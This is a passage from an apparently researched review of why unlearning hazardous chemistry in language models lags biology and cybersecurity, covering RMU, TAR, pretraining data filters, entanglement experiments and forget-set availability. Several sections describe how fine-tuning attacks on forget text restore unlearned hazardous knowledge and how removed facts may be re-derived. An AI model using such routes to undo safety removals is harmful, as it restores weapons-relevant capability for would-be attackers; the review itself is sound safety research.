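On this view, fragments of weapons chemistry appear in the same kinds of documents that contain information about a harmless compound such as caffeine. Suppose a developer wanted a model to forget how to obtain, make and misuse caffeine. A toxicology report would give the amount that makes a person ill, and a patent would describe how a factory extracts it. An industrial safety sheet would explain how to store the powder, a pesticide study would describe its effect on insects, and a military history would explain why armies issued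 it to soldiers. None of these documents is about misusing caffeine, but each contains something the developer wants the model to forget.

A forget set made from such sources would damage the model's harmless knowledge because RMU treats every token in a passage as hazardous. If one paragraph in twenty of a safety manual is hazardous, about 95% of the forget loss comes from the other nineteen, and training pushes the model's activations on ordinary safety advice towards the same meaningless point. Adding safety manuals to the retain set would make the two losses conflict on nearly identical text. Cutting the documents into short passages would help, but someone would have to judge whether each passage is hazardous, and a fragment may look harmless by itself.

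The other half of the problem, missing some of the hazardous text, matters less for unlearning. RMU generalises from a sample, so the forget set has to be representative but not complete. Completeness matters much more to a developer who filters the training data, since the model can learn from any hazardous document the filter misses.

### How well a filter separated biology

Filtering training data is a good test of whether hazardous knowledge can be separated from ordinary text. If that knowledge is scattered through documents that look harmless, a model trained on the filtered data will still learn it.

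O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) ran this test for biology in *Deep Ignorance*, first released in August 2025. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering. Each model's training used 500 billion tokens of general web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality, more specialised text in a stage called annealing.

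The team selected documents in two steps. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, first extracted key terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. This produced a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's plain-language post about the work, *Deep Ignorance*. Documents with two or more of these terms could then go to a classifier, a small language model the team had trained on 198,184 examples. Experts had labelled the examples of hazard-related and general biology, and a language model had labelled the rest.

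The strong filter removed every document the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. This was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in annealing. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in annealing it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared, and so removed 4.96%.

Both filters worked. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP-Bio, but this overstates its knowledge, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore used two modified versions of the test. One is still multiple-choice but drops the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On this version, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but somewhat above a model treated with circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text. The other version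 has the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, and here the filtered models scored at chance. The filtered models showed no apparent net loss in abilities outside biology, as measured by MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

Fine-tuning the filtered models on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related papers, over 10,000 steps, also did not bring them up to the unfiltered model's level. This is good evidence that the documents left in the training data contained little of the relevant knowledge. A further experiment suggests that the knowledge is concentrated even within the removed text. The team fine-tuned models on the 80,000 removed annealing documents that the classifier had scored as most hazardous, and separately on the same amount of text from the WMDP papers. The papers raised WMDP-Bio scores more, but they had an advantage because the benchmark's questions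 came from them.

None of this means that the boundary in biology is sharp. In annealing, the classifier cleared nearly half of what the blocklist had caught:

$$\frac{9.36 - 4.96}{9.36} \approx 47\%$$

Much harmless text therefore uses the vocabulary of hazardous biology. The strong filter removed all of it without visibly reducing general abilities, presumably because the remaining documents contained the same harmless facts. Misclassifying a harmless document does more damage in unlearning, because including it in the forget set trains the model to fail on similar text, while filtering it out only removes one source among many.

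O'Brien and colleagues also did not score the harmless knowledge closest to the hazardous material. They left virology and medical genetics out of their general biology group, because both overlap with WMDP-Bio, and out of their non-biology group too, so a loss in those two subjects would not have shown up in either score.

They expect their method to carry over to other domains, but they tested it only on biology. A chemistry version would need its own list of terms, and if the scatter view is right, that list would catch far more harmless text than the biology list does. This is plausible, but nobody has yet run such a filter to check.

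### Anthropic's filter for weapons content

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training. They compared six ways of detecting it, from matching a list of names to prompting a large model with a written definition of harmful content.

The team measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with the definition, scored 0.96, but running it over the whole training set would have cost too much. The team instead chose a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

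These scores are weaker evidence than they seem that a classifier can find the boundary, because the test was easy. Chen and colleagues lacked labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them. The harmless documents were its answers to MMLU questions in chemistry and biology. A version of the model without refusal training wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. Telling an answer to a textbook question from an answer to a weapons-related one is much easier than judging a toxicology manual or a patent, which may contain both harmless and harmful material.

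On real documents, the team tried a two-step filter that combined the small classifier with the prompted one, which had done best on the synthetic test. The filter slightly raised the model's score on the hazardous questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that harm is too nuanced to define in a simple prompt. Anthropic had a similar problem with a classifier for nuclear content in conversations with Claude, where real exchanges were often ambiguous in ways the synthetic data had not captured. These are the best signs in either project that hazardous text is hard to separate from other text, but neither is specific to chemistry.

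Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the above-chance accuracy with no significant loss on the harmless tests. RMU usually removes more than three quarters, but the two results are only roughly comparable because Anthropic's unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance.

Chen and colleagues report one score for all the hazardous questions and another for harmless chemistry and biology together, with no separate results for chemistry. WMDP has about three times as many biology questions as chemistry questions, so the hazardous score could fall even if filtering failed completely on chemistry. If the test used every question in both parts, a 3.8-point drop in biology accuracy alone would produce the overall drop of 2.9 points. The harmless score is also ambiguous. Chen and colleagues found that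 overly aggressive filtering did most of its damage in natural science, as the scatter view would predict for chemistry, but the loss could just as well have been in biology.

### Whether chemistry is more scattered than biology

Neither filtering study shows that hazardous chemistry is more scattered than hazardous biology. That would require running the same classifier on real documents from both domains and reporting separate error rates, and neither team published such a comparison. The view therefore rests on the breadth of the threat model and on plausible assumptions about the sources.

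Biology has dual-use text too, and unlearning it damages a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The table shows MMLU accuracy before and after Li and colleagues used RMU to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge.

| Model | College biology | Virology | College computer science | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 50.0 → 49.0 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
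| Yi-34B | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 64.0 → 67.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Accuracy dropped slightly on general biology but fell to chance or near it on virology in two of the three models. Using Wikitext as the retain set may be part of the reason. Even so, a loss this large did not stop researchers from working on biology unlearning, so a similar loss in a field such as toxicology would not by itself distinguish chemistry from biology.

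Cybersecurity is harder for the scatter view to explain. Its hazardous text has no equivalent of PubMed and is mixed with large amounts of ordinary programming on public code-sharing pages. Li and colleagues searched GitHub by keyword, had a language model, Mixtral, rate each passage from 0 to 10, and kept only those rated 9 or higher. Passages scored high if they gave enough technical detail to carry out an attack and low if they merely discussed the subject. RMU then removed about 80% of the above-chance accuracy in cybersecurity. The same procedure could be run on patents and safety manuals, although rating passages for complete instructions would miss fragments that are dangerous only in combination.

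Some of chemistry's breadth is also a choice. The biology threat model concentrates on agents that can start a pandemic, and its writers deliberately added little about releasing them. The chemistry model covers the whole path from purchase to deployment, and it includes explosives. A developer could use a much narrower forget set by targeting only the synthesis, purification and analysis of recognised weapons. The WMDP-Chem score might then not fall very far, because the forget set would leave out most of what the test measures.

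Hazardous material does turn up in unexpected places. After the first release of TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues found forget-set material in its retain set. The material came from Magpie-Align, a general collection of instructions and answers. They had been training the model both to forget and to keep some of the same material, so suitable prompts could draw out the knowledge. When they cleaned the collection and retrained with the same settings, the weakness no longer appeared.

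This is a clear case of the boundary between hazardous and ordinary text failing, but it can't be counted as evidence about chemistry. Tamirisa and colleagues don't say which domain the stray content belonged to, and they used the same retain mixture for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so the leak could have affected any of the three. They were also able to fix it, which suggests that they could recognise the material once they looked for it.

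The biology data used for TAR show that unlearning can work even when the forget set is loosely defined. Part of that set came from the Pile, a large public text collection. A language model sorted 49,984 passages by whether they belonged to "Cellular Biology", and 7,558 went into the forget set. Cell biology is mostly harmless, so these passages must have included a lot of ordinary science, yet TAR still brought the WMDP-Bio score close to chance. Any damage to harmless knowledge would show up mainly in related subjects, which the team left out of its measure of what the model kept.

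In one comparison, RMU did as well on chemistry as on biology, so the scattering of hazardous chemistry through ordinary text didn't prevent unlearning there. But the result is limited evidence, because outsiders can't check how much harmless chemistry the private forget set contains, and the published scores don't show how much harmless chemistry the model lost.

The scattering of hazardous chemistry through ordinary text better explains why few groups have tried to unlearn it than why unlearning would fail. A group starting on chemistry has to make many difficult decisions about which documents to include. Li and colleagues had already made these decisions for biology and cybersecurity. But they left chemistry out because of the harm to the model's general abilities, and better document selection would reduce that harm only if the harmful and harmless knowledge are separate inside the model.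 Anthropic has acknowledged that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

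## The view that weapons chemistry cannot be separated from general reaction knowledge

Chemistry unlearning might work poorly even if a developer could label every document perfectly and keep all harmless text out of the forget set, because much of what makes a model useful to an attacker may be general knowledge of how molecules react. Chemistry students learn this same material, and a model without it would be of little use to a chemist.

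This overlap could cause two problems. If a model can infer a removed fact from those it retains, unlearning gives little protection. If the removed and retained knowledge share the same internal structure, unlearning may work but also damage the model's knowledge of legitimate chemistry.

### Working out a preparation from general rules

Aspirin is an ester, a compound that forms when an acid group on one molecule joins a hydroxyl group (an oxygen and a hydrogen atom) on another, releasing water. Fruit flavourings and polyester fibres come from the same kind of reaction, which is taught in any first course on organic chemistry.

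A developer who wanted a model to forget how to make aspirin could put every page about its preparation in the forget set. The model could still learn aspirin's structure from pages about medicine. It could then identify the ester bond and apply the general rule for how esters form backwards to arrive at salicylic acid and acetic acid. Removing that rule would prevent this, but the model would then also be unable to explain the chemistry of flavourings or polyester.

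The rule only gives an outline, though. The hydroxyl group in salicylic acid reacts poorly with acetic acid, so chemists replace the acetic acid with a more reactive form. They also have to find workable conditions and purify the product. Forgetting the page on aspirin might therefore make the model much less useful to a novice, who often can't work out these details, but hardly less useful to an experienced chemist, who can.

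*Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) describes a chemistry model trained on pharmaceutical and materials data, and warns that people could apply the model's general knowledge outside those fields. The paper adds that anyone skilled enough to misuse the model would often already have access to the same knowledge. Both claims are opinions, and the paper doesn't support them with measurements.

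*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the derivation problem a precise form. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the facts a model knows, $U$ the facts that unlearning removes, and $\mathcal{R}$ a set of rules for deducing facts from other facts. Unlearning a target fact $k$ is "deep" only if the rules can't recover $k$ from what is left:

$$k \notin \text{Ded}_{\mathcal{R}}(\mathcal{K} \setminus U)$$

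Here $\text{Ded}_{\mathcal{R}}$ stands for everything that follows from the remaining facts under the rules. If the model has lost $k$ but could still deduce it, the unlearning is "superficial".

By this definition, a developer could make the model forget aspirin's structure and leave ester formation alone, because a deduction fails if any one premise is missing. A user can get around this by looking up the structure and putting it in the prompt. The definition also takes the rules as given, which suits the paper's examples about husbands and wives. But a language model learned its rules of chemistry from text, and unlearning can damage them too.

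Most tests of unlearning don't check whether a model can deduce what was removed. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) criticises two widely used benchmarks, TOFU (questions about invented authors) and MUSE (memorised text), for ignoring whether the target can be reconstructed from related knowledge. The usual WMDP score has the same gap because the model has to pick a letter immediately, with no room to reason. A model could score 25%, the chance level, and still work out some of the answers if it could write out its reasoning first.

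Wrong free-form answers can also contain hazardous detail. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, removed the answer options from WMDP-Bio and had Qwen2.5-14B write answers instead. RMU reduced the share of correct answers from 42.7% to 8.4%. But at least one of three AI judges found actionable detail, such as procedures or quantities, in 13.8% of the unlearned model's answers, compared with 45.0% before unlearning. This isn't evidence that the model deduced the details, because they may be knowledge that RMU didn't remove. The test also didn't include chemistry.

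### Rediscovery as a test

To test deduction, researchers could remove a known preparation from a model and check whether the model can find it again. Yang (2025) proposes this kind of experiment in *Unlearning as Ablation*, but to test whether language models can discover things or only recombine what they remember. The paper reports no results.

The procedure starts with a known result $T$. The experimenter collects its "forget-closure", which includes direct statements of $T$, paraphrases, the intermediate results that lead to it and any longer chains of reasoning that end in $T$. After unlearning all of this, the experimenter gives the model permitted axioms and tools and asks it to derive $T$. Something outside the model has to check the answer. Yang would begin with mathematics, where a proof-checking program can do this, and with algorithms, where hidden test cases can. Yang mentions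 chemistry as a later extension, in which a model would unlearn a well-known synthesis and try to rediscover it from reaction rules.

Yang would regard rediscovery as a success, but for a developer worried about weapons it would mean that the unlearning gave little protection. Researchers could use a harmless compound for the experiment, since it tests whether general rules are enough to recover a specific preparation.

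It is hard to decide what belongs in the forget-closure, the set of results to remove. Aspirin is made by forming an ester, so ester formation could count as an intermediate result to remove, but removing it would damage ordinary chemistry. It could also count as a permitted axiom, but then the model would start with most of the knowledge required to derive the synthesis. Chemistry has no list of axioms as a formal proof system does, so a researcher could get either result depending on where they draw the line.

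An apparent rediscovery could also be a memory that unlearning failed to remove. Yang suggests checking for this with paraphrased questions, probes of the model's activations, and light fine-tuning to see if the knowledge returns. Aspirin would be a poor choice here because so much text mentions it. An obscure, harmless compound whose synthesis uses common reactions would make a clearer test.

### How far the contrast with biology holds

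If derivation explains chemistry's lag, it should be less of a problem in biology. This seems partly true, because many facts about a particular pathogen are accidents of evolution that someone had to measure, and no general principle predicts the genome of a given virus. Li and colleagues print a sample biology question about which of four mutations often appears when a virus adapts to growth in cell culture. The answer would be hard to work out without having read it.

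For WMDP's proxy questions in biology, Li and colleagues chose research that comes before the dangerous step. For cybersecurity, they chose components of an attack, preferring those used mainly for offense. Their chemistry questions are only near the boundary of sensitive information, in topics that also contain harmless material. Unlearning knowledge that is close to a hazard doesn't remove the hazard in the way that unlearning a prerequisite might.

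The benchmark's categories also suggest that its chemistry questions are more general than its biology and cybersecurity questions. Basic science accounts for nearly a third of the chemistry questions. The closest cybersecurity category, background knowledge, makes up 14% of the cybersecurity questions, and biology has no similar category. But the derivation argument applies to only part of WMDP-Chem, since a model can't answer the questions on sourcing, deployment and avoiding detection from reaction rules alone.

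Biology also includes much general knowledge, although WMDP-Bio has no separate category for it. The benchmark has questions on troubleshooting experiments, on assays that measure the characteristics of viruses, and on viral vectors, which gene therapy also uses. Laboratories use many of the same methods on harmless organisms. A model could still explain how to grow cells or copy DNA after unlearning everything about one pathogen.

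*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, sorts 3,773 knowledge questions on biology and chemistry into classes. The two "general enabling" classes hold 1,936 biology questions and 1,533 chemistry questions, together about 92% of the total. These counts depend on which questions the team collected, so they can't show which subject is more general. But they are hard to reconcile with the view that hazardous biology is a list of isolated facts.

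The cybersecurity results are harder to reconcile with this view. About 30% of WMDP-Cyber involves reviewing a function or dissecting a packet of network data, which are general skills that people with no interest in attacks use daily. RMU nevertheless removed about 80% of the above-chance accuracy in cybersecurity. A method can therefore lower the score even when some of the content is general, although the model may also have lost some legitimate skill.

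*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review, cites earlier work showing that molecule-design systems built to find medicines could be redirected towards toxic aims, an example of general chemistry ability turned to harm. Deleting weapons documents would not have removed that ability. But these systems were built to design molecules, which is a different task from explaining how to make them, so the example is weak evidence of what a language model could derive after unlearning.

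### Entanglement and its experimental test

Removing one body of knowledge may harm another even when neither can be deduced from the other. Entanglement is the degree to which the knowledge to be removed and the knowledge to be kept use the same internal structure of the model. Researchers had long assumed that entanglement makes unlearning more damaging, but earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning method, not the model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the model and kept the data and methods fixed.

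The experiment used six small language models, each with 254 million parameters, trained on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The knowledge to be forgotten was biology, which made up about 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an "adjacent" group, and all other articles formed the retain group.

Wybitul and colleagues separated biology from other subjects using Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a training method that reserves a small part of the network for one subject. In each of the 16 layers, they reserved one of 32 attention heads (the units that pass information between tokens) and 64 of 4,096 MLP units. Biology articles changed only this reserved part. For a random 10% of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the model learned to do without it. The remaining 90% trained the whole network as usual. They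 left the reserved part in place after training, whereas in SGTM's original use researchers delete it.

The six models used SGTM for either none of their training steps or the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. To check that this changed the entanglement, the team compared the models' final-layer activations on text from the three groups, using three standard measures of the distance between two sets of points. By all three measures, biology moved farther from the other groups as the share of SGTM rose, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%. The retain and adjacent groups also moved apart, but three to four times less.

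The team then applied three unlearning methods to every model, with four to six settings per method and five random seeds per setting:

- **WGA** raises the model's prediction error on the forget text, concentrating on words it predicts with confidence, and trains normally on the retain text.
- **WDR** also trains on the retain text, but pushes the weights as far as it can from their original values.
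- **RMU** works as it did in 2024.

Unlearning that causes more forgetting usually also causes more damage, so the models have to be compared at equal forgetting. Wybitul and colleagues compared them at the point where the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4. If the loss uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, the model then gives the correct next token about a third less probability than before, on a geometric average. The table shows how much more damage the most entangled model suffered than the most disentangled ones.

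| Method | Damage to retain text | Damage to adjacent text |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping errors | Same ordering, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear ordering |

The result is clearest with WGA. With RMU, the model with 20% SGTM is an exception, because it did about as well as the disentangled ones. RMU also did very little damage, about a hundredth of WDR's on the retain text, and Wybitul and colleagues think its damage to the adjacent text was too small to detect an ordering of the models.

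The experiment's main caveat is that it can't change entanglement alone. SGTM alters the training procedure, which may also change other properties of the model, most obviously localisation, meaning where in the network the knowledge sits. SGTM steers biology knowledge into a few reserved units, so collateral damage might fall because that knowledge is in one place rather than because its representations have moved apart from others. The experiment is still the best available evidence that entanglement is one cause of collateral damage.

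The result is somewhat hard to apply to weapons chemistry. The models were tiny and trained only on Wikipedia, and the team measured next-word prediction, not answers to questions. The models had to forget all of biology, while most of the retained text covered unrelated subjects such as geography and history. A developer removing weapons chemistry would want to keep the rest of chemistry, which is much closer to the material being removed. The retained text on subjects adjacent to biology included chemistry articles, but the team reported no separate result for them, and the subject being forgotten was still biology.

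The experiment also counts against the strongest version of the view. All six models learned from the same articles, yet they differed in how entangled biology was with everything else. The subject matter therefore doesn't determine the degree of entanglement, and a developer who controls the original training could in principle reduce it. Someone who wants to unlearn from an existing model has to work with the entanglement already there.

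### What RMU removed along with the hazardous knowledge

RMU's effect on neighbouring subjects is the best-known collateral damage in this field. Converting the 2024 accuracies of Li and colleagues to shares of above-chance accuracy removed makes it easier to compare the losses in neighbouring subjects with those in the target domains:

| Subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
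| WMDP-Bio (target) | 84% | 89% | 82% |
| Virology | 97% | 108% | 63% |
| College biology | 11% | 8% | 2% |
| WMDP-Cyber (target) | 83% | 84% | 79% |
| Computer security | 50% | 64% | 40% |
| College computer science | 4% | 16% | −8% |

In two of the three models, RMU removed a larger share of introductory virology knowledge than of the hazardous biology knowledge it targeted. MMLU has only 166 virology questions, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap between virology and college biology is far too large to be noise. In cybersecurity, the neighbouring subject kept roughly half of its above-chance accuracy.

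RMU's damage to ordinary virology knowledge came at least partly from the method itself and the use of Wikitext as the retain set, so it does not prove that hazardous and ordinary virology can't be separated. Li and colleagues found that the size of Yi-34B's activations stayed roughly the same on general biology papers that RMU had not trained on. The damage was concentrated in topics close to the target, where the retain set offered least protection. The later method NSRU largely avoided such damage.

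On newer models, RMU can do very different amounts of damage even when the subject is the same. In the free-form test by Lee and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B answered 34.3% of the virology questions correctly before RMU and 24.7% afterwards. It kept about 72% of its correct virology answers but only 20% of its correct hazardous ones, so RMU was far more selective than it had been on Zephyr-7B. On Llama 3.1-8B and Phi-4-14B, however, RMU lowered the average score across MMLU biology, virology and non-science subjects by about 20 points, while leaving more of the hazardous score in place.

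Unlearning some facts can also hurt a model's answers about logically unrelated ones. Jeung and colleagues tested several methods on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors in which facts about one author imply nothing about another. With methods that don't train the model to give a fixed reply, adding a question it had been trained to forget to a prompt lowered its score on the harmless question beside it to about the same level as the forgotten one. So if unlearning weapons chemistry damaged ordinary chemistry, that alone wouldn't prove that both depend on the same reaction rules.

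### Overlap inside the model

Lee and colleagues used a more direct approach for biology by examining the activations of Qwen2.5-14B versions that they had trained to refuse hazardous questions. They took the activations from late in the network, just before the model's answer, and projected them from 5,120 dimensions onto the two directions with the most variation. The region that held 90% of the WMDP-Bio questions also held 43% of the MMLU virology questions.

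The overlap is substantial, but flattening thousands of dimensions to two can make separate groups look mixed. The measurement also uses the positions of whole questions, and two questions may lie close together because they share vocabulary. A chemistry figure obtained in the same way would make this one more useful, but no such measurement of hazardous and ordinary chemistry has been found.

In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) names chemistry among the fields where legitimate and dangerous work share vocabulary and internal representations, but the paper's unlearning experiments use only the cybersecurity forget set.

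The method, OBU, tries to keep unlearning away from harmless knowledge by restricting how the weights can change. Ronchetti ran harmless requests through a model, each the counterpart of a hazardous one, and found the main directions $V$ of the resulting activations. Every change to the weights, $\Delta W$, then passes through a filter:

$$W' = W + \Delta W\,(I - VV^{\top})$$

Here $W$ and $W'$ are the weights before and after unlearning, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If an activation lies entirely along the protected directions, the filter maps it to zero, so the weight change has no effect on it.

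Ronchetti found that harmless knowledge leaves plenty of room for unlearning. In the late layers that OBU changes, protecting 95% of the variation in the harmless activations took only 8% of the dimensions on average, across four models with three to four billion parameters. The protected share was somewhat larger in the early layers, at 11.7%, which Ronchetti attributes to the vocabulary and syntax that harmful and harmless requests have in common. RMU works in fairly early layers, which might contribute to its damage to neighbouring subjects, but Ronchetti doesn't test this.

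Even with room, the unlearning was not selective. The version that trains the model lowered WMDP-Cyber on Granite-4.2-3B from 38.4 to 28.1, but MMLU fell from 52.4 to 32.3. It removed 77% of the above-chance accuracy on WMDP-Cyber and 73% on MMLU, which looks like general damage. Protecting more directions raised MMLU to 43.3, but it also raised WMDP-Cyber to 33.3. On the other three models, the same method at the 95% setting hardly changed either score.

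These results show that a model can suffer heavy losses in general knowledge despite a geometric guarantee. They do not establish that cybersecurity is inseparable from general knowledge, since RMU removed a similar share of cybersecurity knowledge in 2024 while lowering MMLU scores by only one or two points. Granite still complied with 99.8% of the harmless test requests after losing 20 points on MMLU. That test measures only whether the model answers, regardless of whether the answer is correct, so it would also fail to detect a model that answers chemistry questions incorrectly.

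The harmless requests came from *ConceptGuard* (2026), a set of 2,583 matched pairs of harmful and harmless items on 68 dual-use concepts. The most common concepts are cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation. Applying OBU to chemistry would probably require writing many more chemistry pairs first.

### The chemical counterpart of virology

The damage in biology was visible because MMLU includes virology, a subject close to the hazardous material. For chemistry, MMLU has high-school and college chemistry, which correspond more closely to its general biology subjects. It has no subject on toxicology, the most natural counterpart to virology.

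ChemBench, a collection of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, has questions of this kind in its section on toxicity and safety. But *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses that section alongside WMDP-Chem to measure hazardous knowledge. If a model's score on that section fell after chemistry unlearning, one team could report successful forgetting and another collateral damage. Li and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in WMDP by favouring offensive knowledge, because losing defensive knowledge such as safety protocols would hurt legitimate users. However, knowledge of what makes a substance poisonous is both offensive and defensive.

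The reaction-knowledge view may also imply that toxicology is the wrong subject to check for side effects of unlearning. If the hazard lies in general rules, the closest subject is ordinary organic chemistry, and unlearning should lower the college chemistry score as it lowered the virology score. Losing part of the foundations of chemistry would be much more damaging than the loss of specialist knowledge in biology, and would justify the reluctance of Li and colleagues to unlearn chemistry.

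No score for high-school or college chemistry after chemistry unlearning seems to have been published, so this prediction remains untested. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) covers all three hazardous domains and claims scores close to chance, with MMLU better preserved than under more aggressive methods. But a model can lose a whole subject with little change in its overall MMLU score. Zephyr-7B's complete loss of virology lowers its MMLU average by only about 0.3 points. *ICCU* also pools all 57 MMLU subjects into one score.

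In the experiments on Llama-3-8B, RMU unlearned hazardous chemistry with very little loss of accuracy outside the chemistry-related subjects. If hazardous chemistry were tied to scientific reasoning in general, accuracy in those other subjects should have fallen more. Hazardous chemistry could still be tied to the rest of chemistry, which the published score leaves out.

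## The view that there is too little suitable text to train on

A developer can't use RMU to unlearn a subject without text on that subject, because the forget set is RMU's only source of information about what to remove. Chemistry unlearning might therefore have lagged because suitable text is scarce, restricted or too dangerous to share, even if RMU would work well with such text.

### How much the choice of text matters

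Some unlearning methods need most of the text from which the model learned a subject. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason SCRUB did badly in their 2024 experiments. RMU can generalise from a sample, but a poorly chosen sample can ruin the model.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, ran the same methods with several forget sets on each subject. One was a cybersecurity set that Tamirisa and colleagues had collected from CTFtime, a website where people explain how they solved hacking-competition puzzles. With RMU, this set worked about as well on the target as the GitHub text from Li and colleagues. It lowered the WMDP-Cyber score of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 41.5 to 27.0, and the GitHub text lowered it to 24.4. But the CTFtime text reduced the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths, from 50.2%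 to 4.5%, while the GitHub text left it at 48.2%. On Llama-3-8B, the CTFtime text reduced GSM8K accuracy from 75.3% to 1.8%.

Both collections are about hacking, and the CTFtime text has no obvious feature that would destroy a model's ability to do arithmetic. A team that assembled its own chemistry text could get a similar result and wrongly conclude that chemistry can't be unlearned without severely damaging the model.

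### What was available

The table lists the forget sets that Li and colleagues and Tamirisa and colleagues describe.

| Forget set | Source of the text | Size | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, biology | PubMed papers | About 24,500 papers | Released |
| Li and colleagues, cybersecurity | GitHub passages | Not stated | Released |
| Li and colleagues, physics, law and economics | Openly licensed textbooks | Not stated | Released |
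| Tamirisa and colleagues, biology | The Pile and the Camel AI Biology dataset | 7,558 and 54,258 samples | From public collections |
| Tamirisa and colleagues, cybersecurity | CTFtime | Slightly over 18,000 write-ups | From a public website |
| Tamirisa and colleagues, chemistry | Not stated | Not stated | Private |

Tamirisa and colleagues cut the PubMed set into 598,933 samples of about 188 words each, or roughly 110 million words in total. The WMDP paper announces a public release of its data, code and models but doesn't specify whether any conditions apply to particular sets. Other groups have trained on both the biology and the cybersecurity text. The paper's appendices describe no chemistry text.

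### The case for a shortage

Biology has a large open literature on dangerous organisms because doctors and public-health researchers need it. Chemistry may have much less open writing about particular weapons agents, since much of the research on them took place in military programmes whose detailed records governments keep secret. Journals are also unlikely to cover some of what WMDP-Chem tests. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker would have to work without a regulated laboratory or the large chemical suppliers, while published research mostly comes from chemists who have both.

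Publishing a collection of documents could be hazardous even if every one were already public, because it would save an attacker the work of finding and selecting them. Li and colleagues make a similar argument about their benchmark, which they avoided building directly from sensitive information. They concede that even the screened questions might guide misuse.

A forget set is also ideal for undoing the unlearning. Tamirisa and colleagues largely undid RMU's chemistry unlearning with 24 attacks, 22 of which trained on the chemistry forget text. Publishing a chemistry forget set would give users of open models the text they need to restore the knowledge.

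The danger of publishing the text is the more convincing part of this argument, but it applies to the other domains too. Li and colleagues released their cybersecurity text even though they had found that fine-tuning on it restored a model's score.

A scarcity of text is a less convincing explanation, because a language model has to learn chemistry from text. GPT-4 scored 64.7% on WMDP-Chem in 2024, so its training data must have contained a good deal of relevant text. If the most detailed papers are restricted, models trained on public text were probably not trained on them and have nothing from them to unlearn. A model could still have pieced the knowledge together from scattered fragments or worked it out from general rules, but then that would be the obstacle to unlearning, and collecting more specialist papers would not remove it.

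### Screening for sensitive information

In the screening of the WMDP questions, the experts' concerns centred on biology and chemistry, so only those two parts got an extra check by two more experts. The lawyers' export-control review covered the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which apply to military items and technical data, and the US Export Administration Regulations, which apply to goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

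Biology and chemistry went through the same checks, so the screening rules don't explain why only biology got a public forget set. The team reports withholding 122 biology questions but gives no equivalent figure for chemistry, so it is impossible to say which subject caused more concern.

The paper describes these checks for the questions and mentions no separate review of the forget text. The biology text had less need for one because it consisted of published journal papers. A chemistry collection drawn from less orderly sources might have required a review, which could have discouraged the team, but the reason they gave was the likely harm to the model's general abilities.

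### The private chemistry set

Tamirisa and colleagues had enough chemistry text for RMU to bring Llama-3-8B close to chance on WMDP-Chem after 250 training steps. They describe the text only as a private dataset of hazardous chemical security content. They don't explain why it is private, but the most obvious reason is that publishing it could be hazardous.

At least one group had a working chemistry forget set by 2024, which is the best evidence against a plain shortage of text. Several of the group's members contributed to WMDP, so it may have had access to experts and material that a university team would lack. The group did not disclose the set's size or source, so outsiders cannot tell how hard it was to assemble.

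Tamirisa and colleagues report in their appendices that they couldn't find a second collection good enough for their attacks in either chemistry or cybersecurity. The chemistry result seems to support the shortage view, but for cybersecurity they already had the GitHub text from Li and colleagues, which they used for RMU. Their difficulty was therefore at least partly about quality, and it wasn't specific to chemistry.

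### How little text is enough

A small forget set may be sufficient. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, point out that RMU in its standard form uses only the first 600 articles of a source collection of about 25,000. They then tested whether it needs even that many. (A coreset is a small part of a dataset that works as well as the whole.)

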